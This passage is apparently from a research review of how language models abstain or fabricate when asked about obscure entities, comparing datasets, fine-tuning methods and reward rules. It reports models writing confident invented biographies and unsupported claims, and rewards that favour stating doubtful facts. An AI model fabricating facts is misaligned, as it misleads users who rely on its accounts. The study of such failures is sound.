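Li and Shi's NameRank prompt invited the reply "unknown", whereas Brzezinka's prompts did not mention refusing. Li and Shi's 258 news events show how often the models replied "unknown" as events became more obscure. The table shows four of the ten deciles. The last column is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Typical pageviews in first year | Recognised | Refused | Answered without showing recognition |
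|---|---|---|---|
| 2,415 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 39,348 | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 251,374 | 83% | 4% | 13% |
| 3,312,033 | 95% | 1% | 4% |

Refusals rose from 1% to 12% as the events became more obscure, while failures without a refusal rose from 4% to 27%. In the least-viewed decile, the models failed to show recognition 39% of the time and refused in about a third of those cases. In the most-viewed decile, they refused in about a fifth of such cases, but this figure is very rough because the percentages behind it are small and rounded. Most of the rise in refusals therefore comes from the models failing more often, and little, if any, comes from their refusing in a larger share of failures.

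The last column isn't a count of fabrications, because a model that only elaborated on the type of event, place, month and year given in the prompt would fail even if it said nothing false.

Across NameRank, the judge found a specific correct fact in 84,518 answers and none in another 43,831 that were not refusals. If these counts cover the main dataset of 4,685 entities, which would have produced 168,660 answers, then about 40,000 answers were refusals. Refusals would then make up nearly half of the answers without a specific correct fact, compared with about a third for even the most obscure news events. Many of the entities in the main dataset are people, so the difference could reflect the same caution about people that Gemma showed. But many are also more obscure than any of the news events, and a name and a job title give a model less to base an answer on than a dated flood or election.

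These averages also may not describe any particular model, because models differ sharply in how often they refuse. Li and Shi describe one cluster that refuses often on little-known groups, such as the lesser olympiad medalists, and another that never refuses and always writes a confident-looking biography. If half of the 36 models never refused, an average refusal rate of 12% would mean that the other half refused 24% of the time on average.

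Size may partly explain the division. Li and Shi found that smaller open models were more prone to fluent fabrication about invented names, while the leading commercial models refused or at least stated nothing that the judge accepted as true. The four models in Brzezinka's refusal test have 11 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), which is small by current standards. Three of them never refused, but this may be weak evidence of how the largest models behave.

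The prompt's wording also matters, mainly for entities that a model only partly knows. Li and Shi tested models on 136 entities using four versions of the prompt, each inviting the reply "unknown" in slightly different words. Average recognition hardly changed, but any two versions led to different verdicts for 9–10% of entity–model pairs, mostly where recognition was already borderline. Li and Shi suggest that in such cases a small change in the invitation can make a model refuse instead of answering.

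Changing the task has a larger effect. In a separate test, Li and Shi gave pairs of entities to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked which one they knew more about, with "neither" as a permitted answer. When both entities were invented, the models chose "neither" 95–100% of the time. In 684 comparisons between an invented entity and one the model knew, they chose the invented one once.

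These models can thus reject unknown names very reliably when asked only whether they recognize them. Yet GPT-5.4, a close relative of GPT-5.5, listed facts for 22 of the 100 invented subjects in *Beyond Questions*, where the prompt also allowed an empty answer. The two tests used different models and invented names, but the contrast suggests that asking a model to produce text makes it less likely to abstain.

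### Did the models leave claims out?

A model that never refuses could still hold back claims by writing fewer of them about subjects on which it has little information. RiDiC, the dataset of rivers, disasters and cars, allows a rough check because Braslavski and colleagues counted the atomic facts in each answer and measured their precision.

GPT-5 stated an average of 30.0 facts about head rivers and 27.2 about tail rivers, while its precision fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Multiplying these averages gives approximate numbers of supported and unsupported facts:

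- Head: 30.0 × 0.74 = 22.2 supported, leaving 7.8 unsupported.
- Tail: 27.2 × 0.50 = 13.6 supported, leaving 13.6 unsupported.

GPT-5 therefore wrote about three fewer facts on a tail river, but nearly six more of them were unsupported. To bring its precision back up to 0.74 while keeping all 13.6 supported facts, it would have had to leave out about 9 more unsupported facts, for a total of 13.6 / 0.74 = 18.4 facts.

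The same calculation for the other classes, and for Llama-3-8B, gives the following results.

| Class | Model | Facts per answer, head | Facts per answer, tail | Unsupported, head | Unsupported, tail | Further cut needed in tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | GPT-5 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| Disasters | GPT-5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 3.0 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Cars | GPT-5 | 27.0 | 26.7 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
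| Rivers | Llama | 32.4 | 29.9 | 13.6 | 22.4 | 17.0 |
| Disasters | Llama | 28.3 | 26.7 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 10.8 |
| Cars | Llama | 34.0 | 31.4 | 16.0 | 21.4 | 12.5 |

GPT-5 wrote almost exactly as much about obscure disasters and cars as about famous ones. Llama wrote slightly less about obscure entities in every class, but the reduction was far too small to offset its loss of accuracy. Qwen-2.5-7B's results were similar to Llama's.

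The last column gives a sense of scale, but a careful model can fall short of it. Suppose a model states every claim to which it assigns more than a 50% chance of being right. Its claims about the Yangtze might mostly have a 90% chance of being right, and its claims about the Pequonnock a 60% chance. It would state both sets, and its precision would fall from 0.9 for the Yangtze to 0.6 for the Pequonnock, even though it applied the same rule to both.

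Llama can't have been following such a rule successfully. Its precision on tail entities was between 0.25 and 0.43, so even allowing for some true facts that Wikipedia doesn't mention, the average claim was more likely wrong than right. GPT-5's precision of 0.50 on tail rivers is borderline. Many of its claims may have been reasonable guesses, but if some were much more likely to be right than wrong, others must have been more likely to be wrong.

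Fact counts could also miss some caution, because a model might replace a doubtful date with a safe generality, such as a remark that a river supports local wildlife, without changing the number of facts. There is a hint of this in RiDiC. Braslavski and colleagues counted the different words the models used as their answers accumulated, and found that answers about less popular disasters and rivers used a smaller vocabulary. There was almost no difference for cars.

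Vaguer writing would produce that result, but so would inventing similar details for many small rivers. GPT-5's answers on rivers also became shorter, falling 18% from 11.8 sentences in the head to 9.6 in the tail. But the number of facts fell by only 9%, so sentences about obscure rivers contained slightly more facts than sentences about famous ones. This suggests that the answers did not become vaguer overall.

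GPT-5 cut back more in Chinese. Its answers on rivers went from 28.1 facts in the head to 22.2 in the tail, and its precision fell from 0.50 to 0.35. That works out to 14.1 unsupported facts in the head and 14.4 in the tail, while the number of supported facts nearly halved. If GPT-5 had been leaving out the claims it was most likely to get wrong, we would expect more of the reduction to come from unsupported facts. The automatic checker is less reliable in Chinese, though, so these figures are less certain than the English ones.

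### Missing river lengths

River lengths give better evidence that GPT-5 may have left out information. Braslavski and colleagues could check a length against Wikidata only if the answer gave one, so the number of rivers they checked shows roughly how often each model stated a length.

| Model | Head (81 rivers) | Torso (200 rivers) | Tail (719 rivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 81 | 187 | 496 |
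| Qwen | 78 | 187 | 507 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 179 | 420 |

These counts include only rivers with a length in Wikidata, so dividing them by the number of rivers in each tier could understate how often a model stated a usable length. All 81 head rivers had a Wikidata length, since Llama's count is 81, so GPT-5 stated a usable length for 76 of 81, or 94%. In the tail, at least 507 rivers had one, since that is Qwen's count, so GPT-5's rate was at most 420 out of 507, or 83%.

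Chance would not easily produce a fall of at least 11 points. Llama's lead over GPT-5 also grew, from 5 more lengths stated in the head to 76 more in the tail. Length is one of the first facts in an article on a river, so a model is less likely to omit it by accident than to omit a minor tributary or a nearby village.

Braslavski and colleagues report these counts only as part of their accuracy test and do not conclude that the counts show claim withholding. GPT-5 may simply have dropped the length for brevity, as it wrote fewer sentences about tail rivers. The researchers also searched for lengths with a fixed text pattern, which could have missed some phrasings that GPT-5 used more often for small rivers.

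If GPT-5 did leave out lengths it was uncertain about, the omissions would also affect the comparison of errors. Its average error on tail rivers was much lower than Llama's, but that average covers only the rivers for which it gave a length. Skipping the hardest rivers would lower the average, just as refusing the hardest prompts raises a FActScore. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because Llama gave only 76 more lengths and its errors on them would have had to be enormous.

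To test whether the omissions were selective, researchers could ask GPT-5 directly for the length of each tail river, including those whose lengths it originally left out. If it was wrong much more often about the omitted lengths than about the ones it had included, that would be good evidence that it had left out claims it was likely to get wrong. If it was equally accurate on both, the shorter answers would be a matter of style.

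## What abstention training changes in answers about rare entities

Few released models abstain much on obscure subjects, but fine-tuning can change that. In one set of experiments, three small models that had refused almost no requests for biographies refused between 12% and 49% of them after training, and their remaining answers were much shorter. The share of supported facts at least doubled. These averages don't show whether the models dropped the claims they would have got wrong, or whether they did so mainly on rare entities.

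### How a model learns its default answer

Kang and colleagues proposed an explanation of how fine-tuning teaches a model to respond when it lacks knowledge of a subject. They call a prompt "unfamiliar" if the base model, the version before fine-tuning, tends to answer it wrongly. Unfamiliarity therefore measures the base model's accuracy rather than how often the name appeared in its training data.

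Suppose developers fine-tune a model on short biographies, including one of a famous physicist and one of an obscure painter. The model already links the physicist's name to her field and birthplace, so it can use those links to match the target text. It has no such links for the painter, so from her biography and hundreds like it, it can learn only what kind of text follows an unfamiliar name, such as a nationality, a profession and a date of birth. When it later encounters another unfamiliar name, it will write the same kind of text with invented details. If the targets for unfamiliar names had been "I don't know", the model would have learned to write that instead.

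Kang and colleagues call this default an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P(y), s_i)$$

Here *D*<sub>unf</sub> is the set of unfamiliar training examples, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the target or scoring rule for prompt *x<sub>i</sub>*, and *L* is the training loss, which is lower when the output fits *s<sub>i</sub>* better. The guess is the single distribution over answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples. It doesn't depend on the prompt.

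One experiment with multiple-choice questions changed only the unfamiliar training examples. The model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards the distribution of correct letters in those examples, whether that was half B and half C or an even spread from A to D.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards or penalises them, gave a similar result. Kang and colleagues added abstaining as a fifth option to four-choice questions and tried two scoring rules. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, but the first also deducted 3 for abstaining, while the second deducted nothing. A random guess among the four answers scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than abstaining under the first rule and worse under the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained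 under the first rule guessed more often, and the model trained under the second abstained more often.

### Penalising false facts in biographies

Kang and colleagues scored each claim in a biography separately, adding 2 points if it was true and subtracting 3 if it was false. A claim with probability *p* of being true therefore earns 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.6. The best policy is to state every claim above that threshold and leave out the rest.

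They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the opening sentences of Wikipedia entries about 104,539 people, then continued with reinforcement learning. FActScore was too slow to score every answer during training, so they trained a reward model to predict its scores, using 10,000 answers that FActScore had already scored.

A reward model also falls back on a default when scoring unfamiliar claims. Kang and colleagues trained one version on answers from GPT-3.5, which include true facts that Llama lacks, so it learned to give obscure claims high scores. They trained another on Llama's own answers, which are usually wrong about unfamiliar people, so it learned to give obscure claims low scores.

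In biographies of 5,000 other people, the average share of true facts was 47% after ordinary fine-tuning, 53% after reinforcement learning with the generous reward model and 64% with the stricter one. For the plots of books and films, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

Kang and colleagues also broke the results down by how unfamiliar the subject was, measured by the average number of false facts in two answers from the base model. At every level of unfamiliarity, the model trained with the stricter reward model wrote at least as many true facts as the ordinary fine-tuned model and far fewer false ones. On unfamiliar subjects, such as the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, it gave less informative answers instead of refusing.

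This is good evidence that training can reduce false claims without losing true ones. But the comparison starts from a model that had learned to write roughly one sentence per person, so it had few true facts to lose. The breakdown also groups results by the base model's errors rather than by popularity, so it can't show whether the model treated a rare but well-learned person differently from a famous one.

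### Leaving out unfamiliar people or unfamiliar claims

Leaving out unfamiliar training examples, which might teach a model to invent, made little difference to FActScore on biographies in *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025). Gong and colleagues divided training data into known and unknown halves and fine-tuned separate models on each. They counted a fact as known if the model could produce it under at least one of several prompts.

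| Model | Training length | Trained on unknown | Trained on known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stopped early | 55.5% | 58.3% |
| | Full | 46.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Stopped early | 47.3% | 49.2% |
| | Full | 36.7% | 39.6% |

Training for too long lowered precision by 9 to 11 points, several times the effect of the unknown examples. Adding sample biographies to the test prompt changed scores by less than 2 points. On EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions, training Llama on known facts instead of unknown ones raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. The difference in biographies may be smaller because even a well-known person's biography contains details that the model hasn't learned. The biography results are average precision scores, without fact counts or refusal rates, so we can't tell from them whether either kind of training made the models abstain.

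*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) removes individual claims from the training data instead of whole people. A base model writes a draft biography, and a larger model compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. The training answer contains only the correct claims, or "Unsure from here" if there are none. Developers can make the model more cautious by starting from a less accurate draft. For mathematics and other step-by-step tasks, the training answer stops at the first mistake.

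When Llama3-70B was trained with the most cautious version of HALT, 87% of its statements were correct on average across biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it gave only about half as many correct statements, which covered 25% of those needed for a full answer. For every 100 statements needed, this works out to roughly 25 correct and 4 wrong with HALT, compared with 47 correct and 45 wrong with ordinary fine-tuning.

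HALT's biographies came from a random sample of people on Wikipedia, so many were obscure. In a comparison judged by GPT-5, a less cautious version beat the original model on 66% of the biography prompts. Across models and subjects, HALT's combined score for correctness and completeness was on average 4% better than those of the alternatives, which included training models either to answer in full or to say "I don't know", so removing individual claims had a fairly small advantage. These figures don't show how the omissions varied with popularity.

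### Training on claims the model already believes

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates the effect of writing less from the effect of choosing better claims. It starts with ten biographies that a model wrote of each training subject and splits them into claims. One filter keeps the claims that Wikipedia supports. Another uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal state as the model processes the claim. The researchers trained the probe on claims about other people, with labels from Wikipedia, and treat its predictions as what the model believes.

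Another model joined the claims that passed the filter into a paragraph. If none passed, the training answer became "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" the person. To control for length, the researchers kept the same number of claims about each person under every filter, and they also tried choosing that number of claims at random. The training set covered 7,207 people. The test set covered 932 others, with five biographies generated for each.

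The last two columns below come from multiplying the published averages, so they are approximate. They count refusals as containing no facts.

| Model | Training answers | Precision | Facts per answer | Refused | Supported facts per prompt | Unsupported facts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18.5 | 43.9 |
| | Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 4.1 | 3.3 |
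| | Own claims, random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| | Own claims, Wikipedia filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| | Own claims, probe filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | No further training | 31.6% | 78.1 | 0% | 24.7 | 53.4 |
| | Wikipedia text | 32.9% | 15.5 | 2.2% | 5.0 | 10.2 |
| | Own claims, random | 42.2% | 15.5 | 5.6% | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| | Own claims, Wikipedia filter | 60.5% | 13.2 | 9.1% | 7.3 | 4.7 |
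| | Own claims, probe filter | 65.9% | 12.7 | 11.9% | 7.4 | 3.8 |

Training on Wikipedia text cut Llama's answers from 78 facts to about 16 but hardly changed their precision, so writing less doesn't by itself make answers more accurate. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, since Wikipedia's text is accurate but contains many details that Llama can only learn to imitate.

For Mistral, training on randomly kept claims produced about half of the total gain in precision. Refusals may explain part of that, because the random version was presumably trained to refuse questions about the same people as the filtered versions. Replacing the random claims with claims selected with the probe cut unsupported facts from 4.2 to 1.7 per prompt and raised supported facts from 4.8 to 5.7. Answer length and refusal rate hardly changed, so the model must have become better at choosing which claims to make.

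Some of that improvement came from choosing vaguer claims. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the probe accepted that he was born in Germany but rejected that he was a professor at the University of Halle, although Wikipedia confirms it. One answer from the trained Mistral reads "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Each claim could count as supported, but the reader learns almost nothing. Two people rated 100 of the model's answers on a scale from 0 (trivial or refused) to 2 (detailed). The average was 0.95, and only 37% received a 2 from both raters.

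Refusals also depended heavily on the training subject. Mistral refused 45% of biography prompts after training on book and film plots, but only 3% after training on medical terms. After training on biographies, it refused 29% of biography prompts, 2.5% of plot prompts and none of the medical prompts. Mistral's knowledge of the test subjects can hardly have changed much between these runs, so a refusal rate reflects the training answers at least as much as what the model knows.

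### Which people benefited most

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* is one of the few papers to break down results by how often names appear in training data. The researchers used RedPajama, a public collection of training text, as a stand-in for the models' own training data and counted how often each test name appeared in it. They split the names into quarters by frequency and compared the probe filter with the Wikipedia filter in each quarter. The table shows how many points of precision the probe filter added on biographies.

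| Frequency of name | Mistral | Llama-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 19.0 | 11.6 | 8.5 |
| Second quarter | 18.9 | 12.7 | 14.1 |
| Third quarter | 16.9 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Most frequent quarter | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.5 |

For all three models, the gain was smallest for the most frequent names. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. For medical terms, for example, the gains were fairly even across frequency levels.

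The size of these gains is less certain than their order. Mistral's four figures average about 15 points, but its overall precision with the probe filter was only 7 points higher than with the Wikipedia filter. The average over equal quarters should match the overall difference, so the two analyses must have combined the answers differently. Counting how often a name appears also mixes up people who share it.

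If the pattern is right, the choice of training claims affected precision more for people with rarer names. But the pattern comes from comparing only the precision of two trained models, so it doesn't show that they refused to answer about more of those people or wrote less about them.

### Asking for a chosen level of precision

A model could instead learn to adjust its caution to the request. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained Mistral-7B on biographies with precision targets from 10% to 100%. For each person in the training set, Mistral wrote an answer and rated how likely each fact was to be true. The researchers then removed the least likely facts until the FActScore reached the target. Each test prompt asked for a biography of one of 183 other people and told the model to output information it was, for example, 90% confident in.

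| Requested precision | Original model, no target in prompt | Original model, target in prompt | Trained model, target in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The table shows the share of answers that reached each target. Asking the original model for more precision did not help. Training did, but more than three quarters of the trained model's answers with a 100% target still contained an unsupported fact. Oddly, a larger share of answers met the 100% target than the 90% one, although a perfect answer meets both. This is probably because the model wrote much less when asked for 100%, and an answer with few facts is more likely to be perfect. Across its targets, the trained model gave fewer facts as it became more precise, though generally more than the original model at similar precision.

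The training procedure leaves out some examples, probably mostly for rare people. If no part of an answer could reach a target, the researchers made no training example for that person and target. Ten targets for each of 450 training people could have produced 4,500 examples, but there were only 3,302. The missing quarter must come from answers with few or no facts that were both true and rated as likely. The model was therefore never trained on a refusal, or even a very short answer, for the people it knew least about. The published results are averages over all 183 test people, so they don't show whether the model abstained more on rare ones.

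### From short questions to biographies

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five methods, two of which reward abstention on short questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested it on 490 of FActScore's biography prompts. Their checker compared each claim with web search results.

| Training method | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision |
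|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 37.4% |

Precision here is an average over answers, and an answer with no claims scores zero. A refusal therefore lowers the average, whereas FActScore leaves refusals out of it.

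KnowRL trains on short questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, answering therefore scores higher than declining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. This caution did not carry over to biographies, which became longer and less precise. With FAITH, which also rewards suitable refusals, biographies became very short. Its training answers were only a few words long, and the model learned to answer almost everything that way. It refused none of 1,000 short questions from the SimpleQA test, so its short biographies are better explained by a habit of brevity than by awareness of missing knowledge.

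The other three methods train on long answers. FLAME ranks a model's own answers by precision and trains the model to prefer the more precise ones, while FactAlign marks whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. Neither changed precision significantly. FLAME's answers lost 1.4 supported and 2.7 unsupported claims, but more than half of the claims were unsupported before training, so removing claims with little regard to whether they were supported would give a similar result.

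FactGRPO is the name that Amatya and colleagues give to the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). The main part of its reward is

$$\frac{F}{T + 1}$$

where *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number of supported ones. The full reward can also include terms for detail and relevance, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes as a safeguard against very short answers.

This formula gives little reason to abstain on rare entities. Suppose a model writes ten claims about an obscure person and two are true. The answer scores 2/11, or 0.18, while a refusal scores 0. Under Kang and colleagues' rule, the same answer would lose 20 points and a refusal would lose none. Adding a claim with probability *p* of being supported raises the expected value of *F*/(*T* + 1) whenever *p* is above the current *F*/(*T* + 1). If nine of ten claims about a famous person are supported, a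 new claim raises the expected score only if its probability is above 9/11, or 82%. For the obscure person the threshold is 18%, so the formula sets a much lower standard for claims about people the model knows less about.

Refusals on SimpleQA fell from 81% to 41% after FactGRPO training, and accuracy on attempted questions fell from 18% to 9%. But on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, refusals rose from 11% to 37%. The reward can't be the only cause of these changes, and Amatya and colleagues point to a change in answer format.

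Their results don't rule out larger gains under other conditions. They trained each method once, with a small model and less computation than the original papers, and FactGRPO received only a tenth of its published training in the original setup. When they rebuilt FLAME with a 70-billion-parameter model, its biography FActScore exceeded the published figure. Still, the failures of KnowRL and FAITH suggest that learning to abstain on short questions doesn't teach a model which claims to leave out of a biography. Yang and colleagues found much the same for hedging. All the biography figures are averages, so they can't show whether the methods behaved differently on rare people.

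### The cost in true facts

More precise answers usually contained fewer true facts. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, the probe filter reduced Mistral's supported facts from about 18.5 to 5.7 per prompt and removed about 42 unsupported ones. Llama lost about 17 supported facts and 50 unsupported ones per prompt. Most of the loss came from shorter answers rather than refusals. Even if Mistral had refused no prompts after training, it would have given only about 8 supported facts per answer.

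For short questions, researchers can measure such losses directly. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts test questions by whether the model answered them correctly before training, then checks whether it still answers the known ones and declines the unknown ones. For long answers, one version of HALT's completeness score similarly compares the trained model's correct statements with those in the base model's answer. Neither separates rare entities from popular ones. Kang and colleagues come closest. They found no loss of true facts even for the least familiar people, but only relative to a model that wrote very short biographies.

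GPT-5's answers in RiDiC suggest how many supported facts abstention training could remove from answers about rare entities. On the least-viewed rivers, only half of its roughly 27 facts per answer were supported. If the model could distinguish its true claims from its false ones perfectly, training with Kang and colleagues' 60% threshold would remove only the false ones. If it instead gave every claim about a 50% chance of being right, the same threshold would remove everything, including about 14 supported facts per river. On the most-viewed rivers, where 74% of its facts were supported, a model that gave every claim a 74% chance would keep them all.

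## Three explanations of abstention on rare entities

Suppose a model readily writes about Marie Curie but refuses to write about an obscure Slovak chemist. The model may be reacting to the spelling of the chemist's name, to the name's rarity in its training data, or to its lack of facts about her, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

A model using the name-form shortcut abstains because of how a name is spelled or how unusual it looks. The shortcut requires no memory of the person, so even a program with no information about any chemist could apply it.

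In the familiarity shortcut, a model abstains because its internal signal of familiarity with a name is weak, regardless of what facts it contains about the entity. Brzezinka points out that a model can register that an entity exists without containing any useful information about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which the mechanism for recognising an entity seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about it.

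Self-knowledge means that the model tends to abstain when it can't state the facts correctly and to answer when it can, even among equally popular entities. This definition is behavioural, so it doesn't require anything like human introspection.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, distinguish information about the question, which is the same for every model, from information about the model answering it. They criticise the SelfAware dataset for labelling questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for everyone. A model needs reading comprehension to recognise such questions, but it doesn't need to be aware of its own knowledge.

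The three explanations differ in the information a model uses to decide whether to abstain. The spelling of a name is part of the question itself. Familiarity depends on the text the model was trained on, but it applies to the entity as a whole, while self-knowledge requires information about each fact. A model could use all three at once, so the practical question is how much each contributes to abstention.

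### The argument for a shortcut

The case for thinking that abstention training teaches a shortcut has three premises:

1. Most "I don't know" labels in the training data fall on rare entities.
2. Training favours the easiest cue that fits the labels, and a name's spelling or familiarity is an easier cue than knowledge of each fact.
3. After training, models abstain more on rare entities.

The evidence on labels is fairly good. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the common practice of labelling a question "unknown" if the model gets it wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 statements such as "Barack Obama studied in the city of", and sorted the subjects into three bins by Wikipedia pageviews. The model was right 5% of the time in the lowest bin and 52% in the highest. Labelling by correctness would therefore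 put "I don't know" on 95% of the statements about the least popular subjects, but also on 48% of those about the most popular.

Popularity can't account for all of those labels. Cheang and colleagues divided the errors by how much the subject's name had influenced the answer, measured by blocking the model's attention to the name. In 84% of errors, the name had relatively little influence, and pageviews separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen error had a less popular subject than a randomly chosen correct answer about 87% of the time. In the other errors, the name had more influence. A model that gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago, for example, is probably drawing on a real association between him and the city. For these errors, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance. A model that relied on popularity could therefore fit most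 of the labels, but it would miss many errors about famous people.

The premise about easy cues comes from research on simpler networks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with one cue that matched the label 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but amplified to make it easier to extract. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the less reliable cue. Adding layers strengthened this bias.

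Questions contain easy cues to whether a model will answer correctly. Seo and colleagues used a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether LLaMA-3-8B, a model about 350 times larger, would answer correctly. The small model's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. On the dataset with the highest score, it fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the test questions came from different subject areas than the training questions, so the small model had probably learned which areas LLaMA was weak in.

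Spelling is informative too. Brzezinka found that classifiers given only the letters of a name could separate his real Polish entities from the invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79.

However, it is unclear how well Hermann and colleagues' results apply to abstention training. They studied image classifiers and small networks trained on synthetic data. Abstention training starts with a pretrained language model, and signals of what it knows may be as easy to extract as a name's spelling. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is hard to quantify outside toy datasets, so we can't simply look up which cue is easiest for a large model to extract. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) says there has been little research on how individual training examples produce abstention.

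Using an easy cue isn't always a mistake, either. When two cues are correlated, even the best possible classifier may rely partly on the less reliable one, so Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that level as bias. Someone unsure whether they remember an author's birthplace can reasonably consider that they have barely heard of the author.

Some evidence suggests that models abstain more on rare entities, though many models never abstain at all. Gemma refused far more often on obscure athletes than on well-known ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) compared abstention on rare, common and non-existent concepts across 64 combinations of model, prompt type and dataset. Abstention on non-existent concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare concepts, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. Models seem to treat rare concepts somewhat like ones that don't exist.

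But self-knowledge also predicts this. A model can learn fewer facts about an entity when its training data contains less text about it, so a model with perfect self-knowledge would abstain more on rare entities. On Cheang and colleagues' statements, it would abstain on 95% of the lowest bin and 48% of the highest. It would also treat a rare concept much like an invented one if it knew almost nothing about either. Higher abstention on rare entities is therefore almost no evidence that a model uses a shortcut rather than self-knowledge.

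The argument makes a shortcut plausible but doesn't establish one. Establishing it would require evidence that a model abstains on rare entities it knows about, or that it answers questions about popular entities it doesn't know about.

In Li and Shi's comparisons between pairs of entities, each model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel of models recognised the entities. Among entities the model demonstrably knew, its ranking had a correlation of about zero with its own record. The models seem to have relied on general fame. But ranking two names is a different task from deciding whether to answer a question, so this result is only suggestive evidence about abstention.

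### Two models with the same overall results

This example shows how a shortcut can look like self-knowledge. Suppose researchers ask two models 1,000 questions, 500 about popular entities and 500 about rare ones. Both models know the answers to 400 of the popular questions and 100 of the rare ones. Model A refuses every question about a rare entity and answers the rest. Model B refuses 80% of the questions it can't answer and 20% of those it can, whether the entity is popular or rare.

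| Questions | Number | Refused by A | Refused by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, known | 400 | 0 | 80 |
| Popular, unknown | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Rare, known | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Rare, unknown | 400 | 400 | 320 |

Over all 1,000 questions, each model refuses 400 of the 500 it can't answer (80%) and 100 of the 500 it can (20%). Each answers the other 500 questions and gets 400 of them right. Any overall score based on these counts is therefore the same for every model.

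The models differ within each band. Model A refuses none of the popular questions and all of the rare ones, so its refusal rate within a band is the same for known and unknown questions. In both bands, Model B is 60 percentage points more likely to refuse an unknown question than a known one.

Model B also refuses more rare questions (340 of 500, or 68%) than popular ones (160 of 500, or 32%), although rarity has no direct effect on whether it refuses. The increase comes entirely from the larger number of rare questions that it can't answer.

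Real training results are often pooled. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), replacing the answers to unknown training examples with "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43% to 62%. In the example above, accuracy is 50% if a model answers everything and 80% for both A and B. Such an improvement shows that the questions the model refuses are harder on average, but the model could have picked them out by popularity alone.

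### Testing within a popularity band

To remove the effect of popularity, researchers can compare known and unknown questions within a group of similarly popular entities. For band *b*, the difference is

$$\Delta_b = P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{unknown}, b) - P(\text{abstain} \mid \text{known}, b)$$

The difference is about 0 in every band for a model that responds only to popularity, and 1 (100 percentage points) for a model with perfect self-knowledge. For Model B, it is 0.6.

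To apply the test, researchers have to measure knowledge separately from abstention, because models may abstain even when they know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions where they had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. Their accuracy was about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the models guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about a third of these questions.

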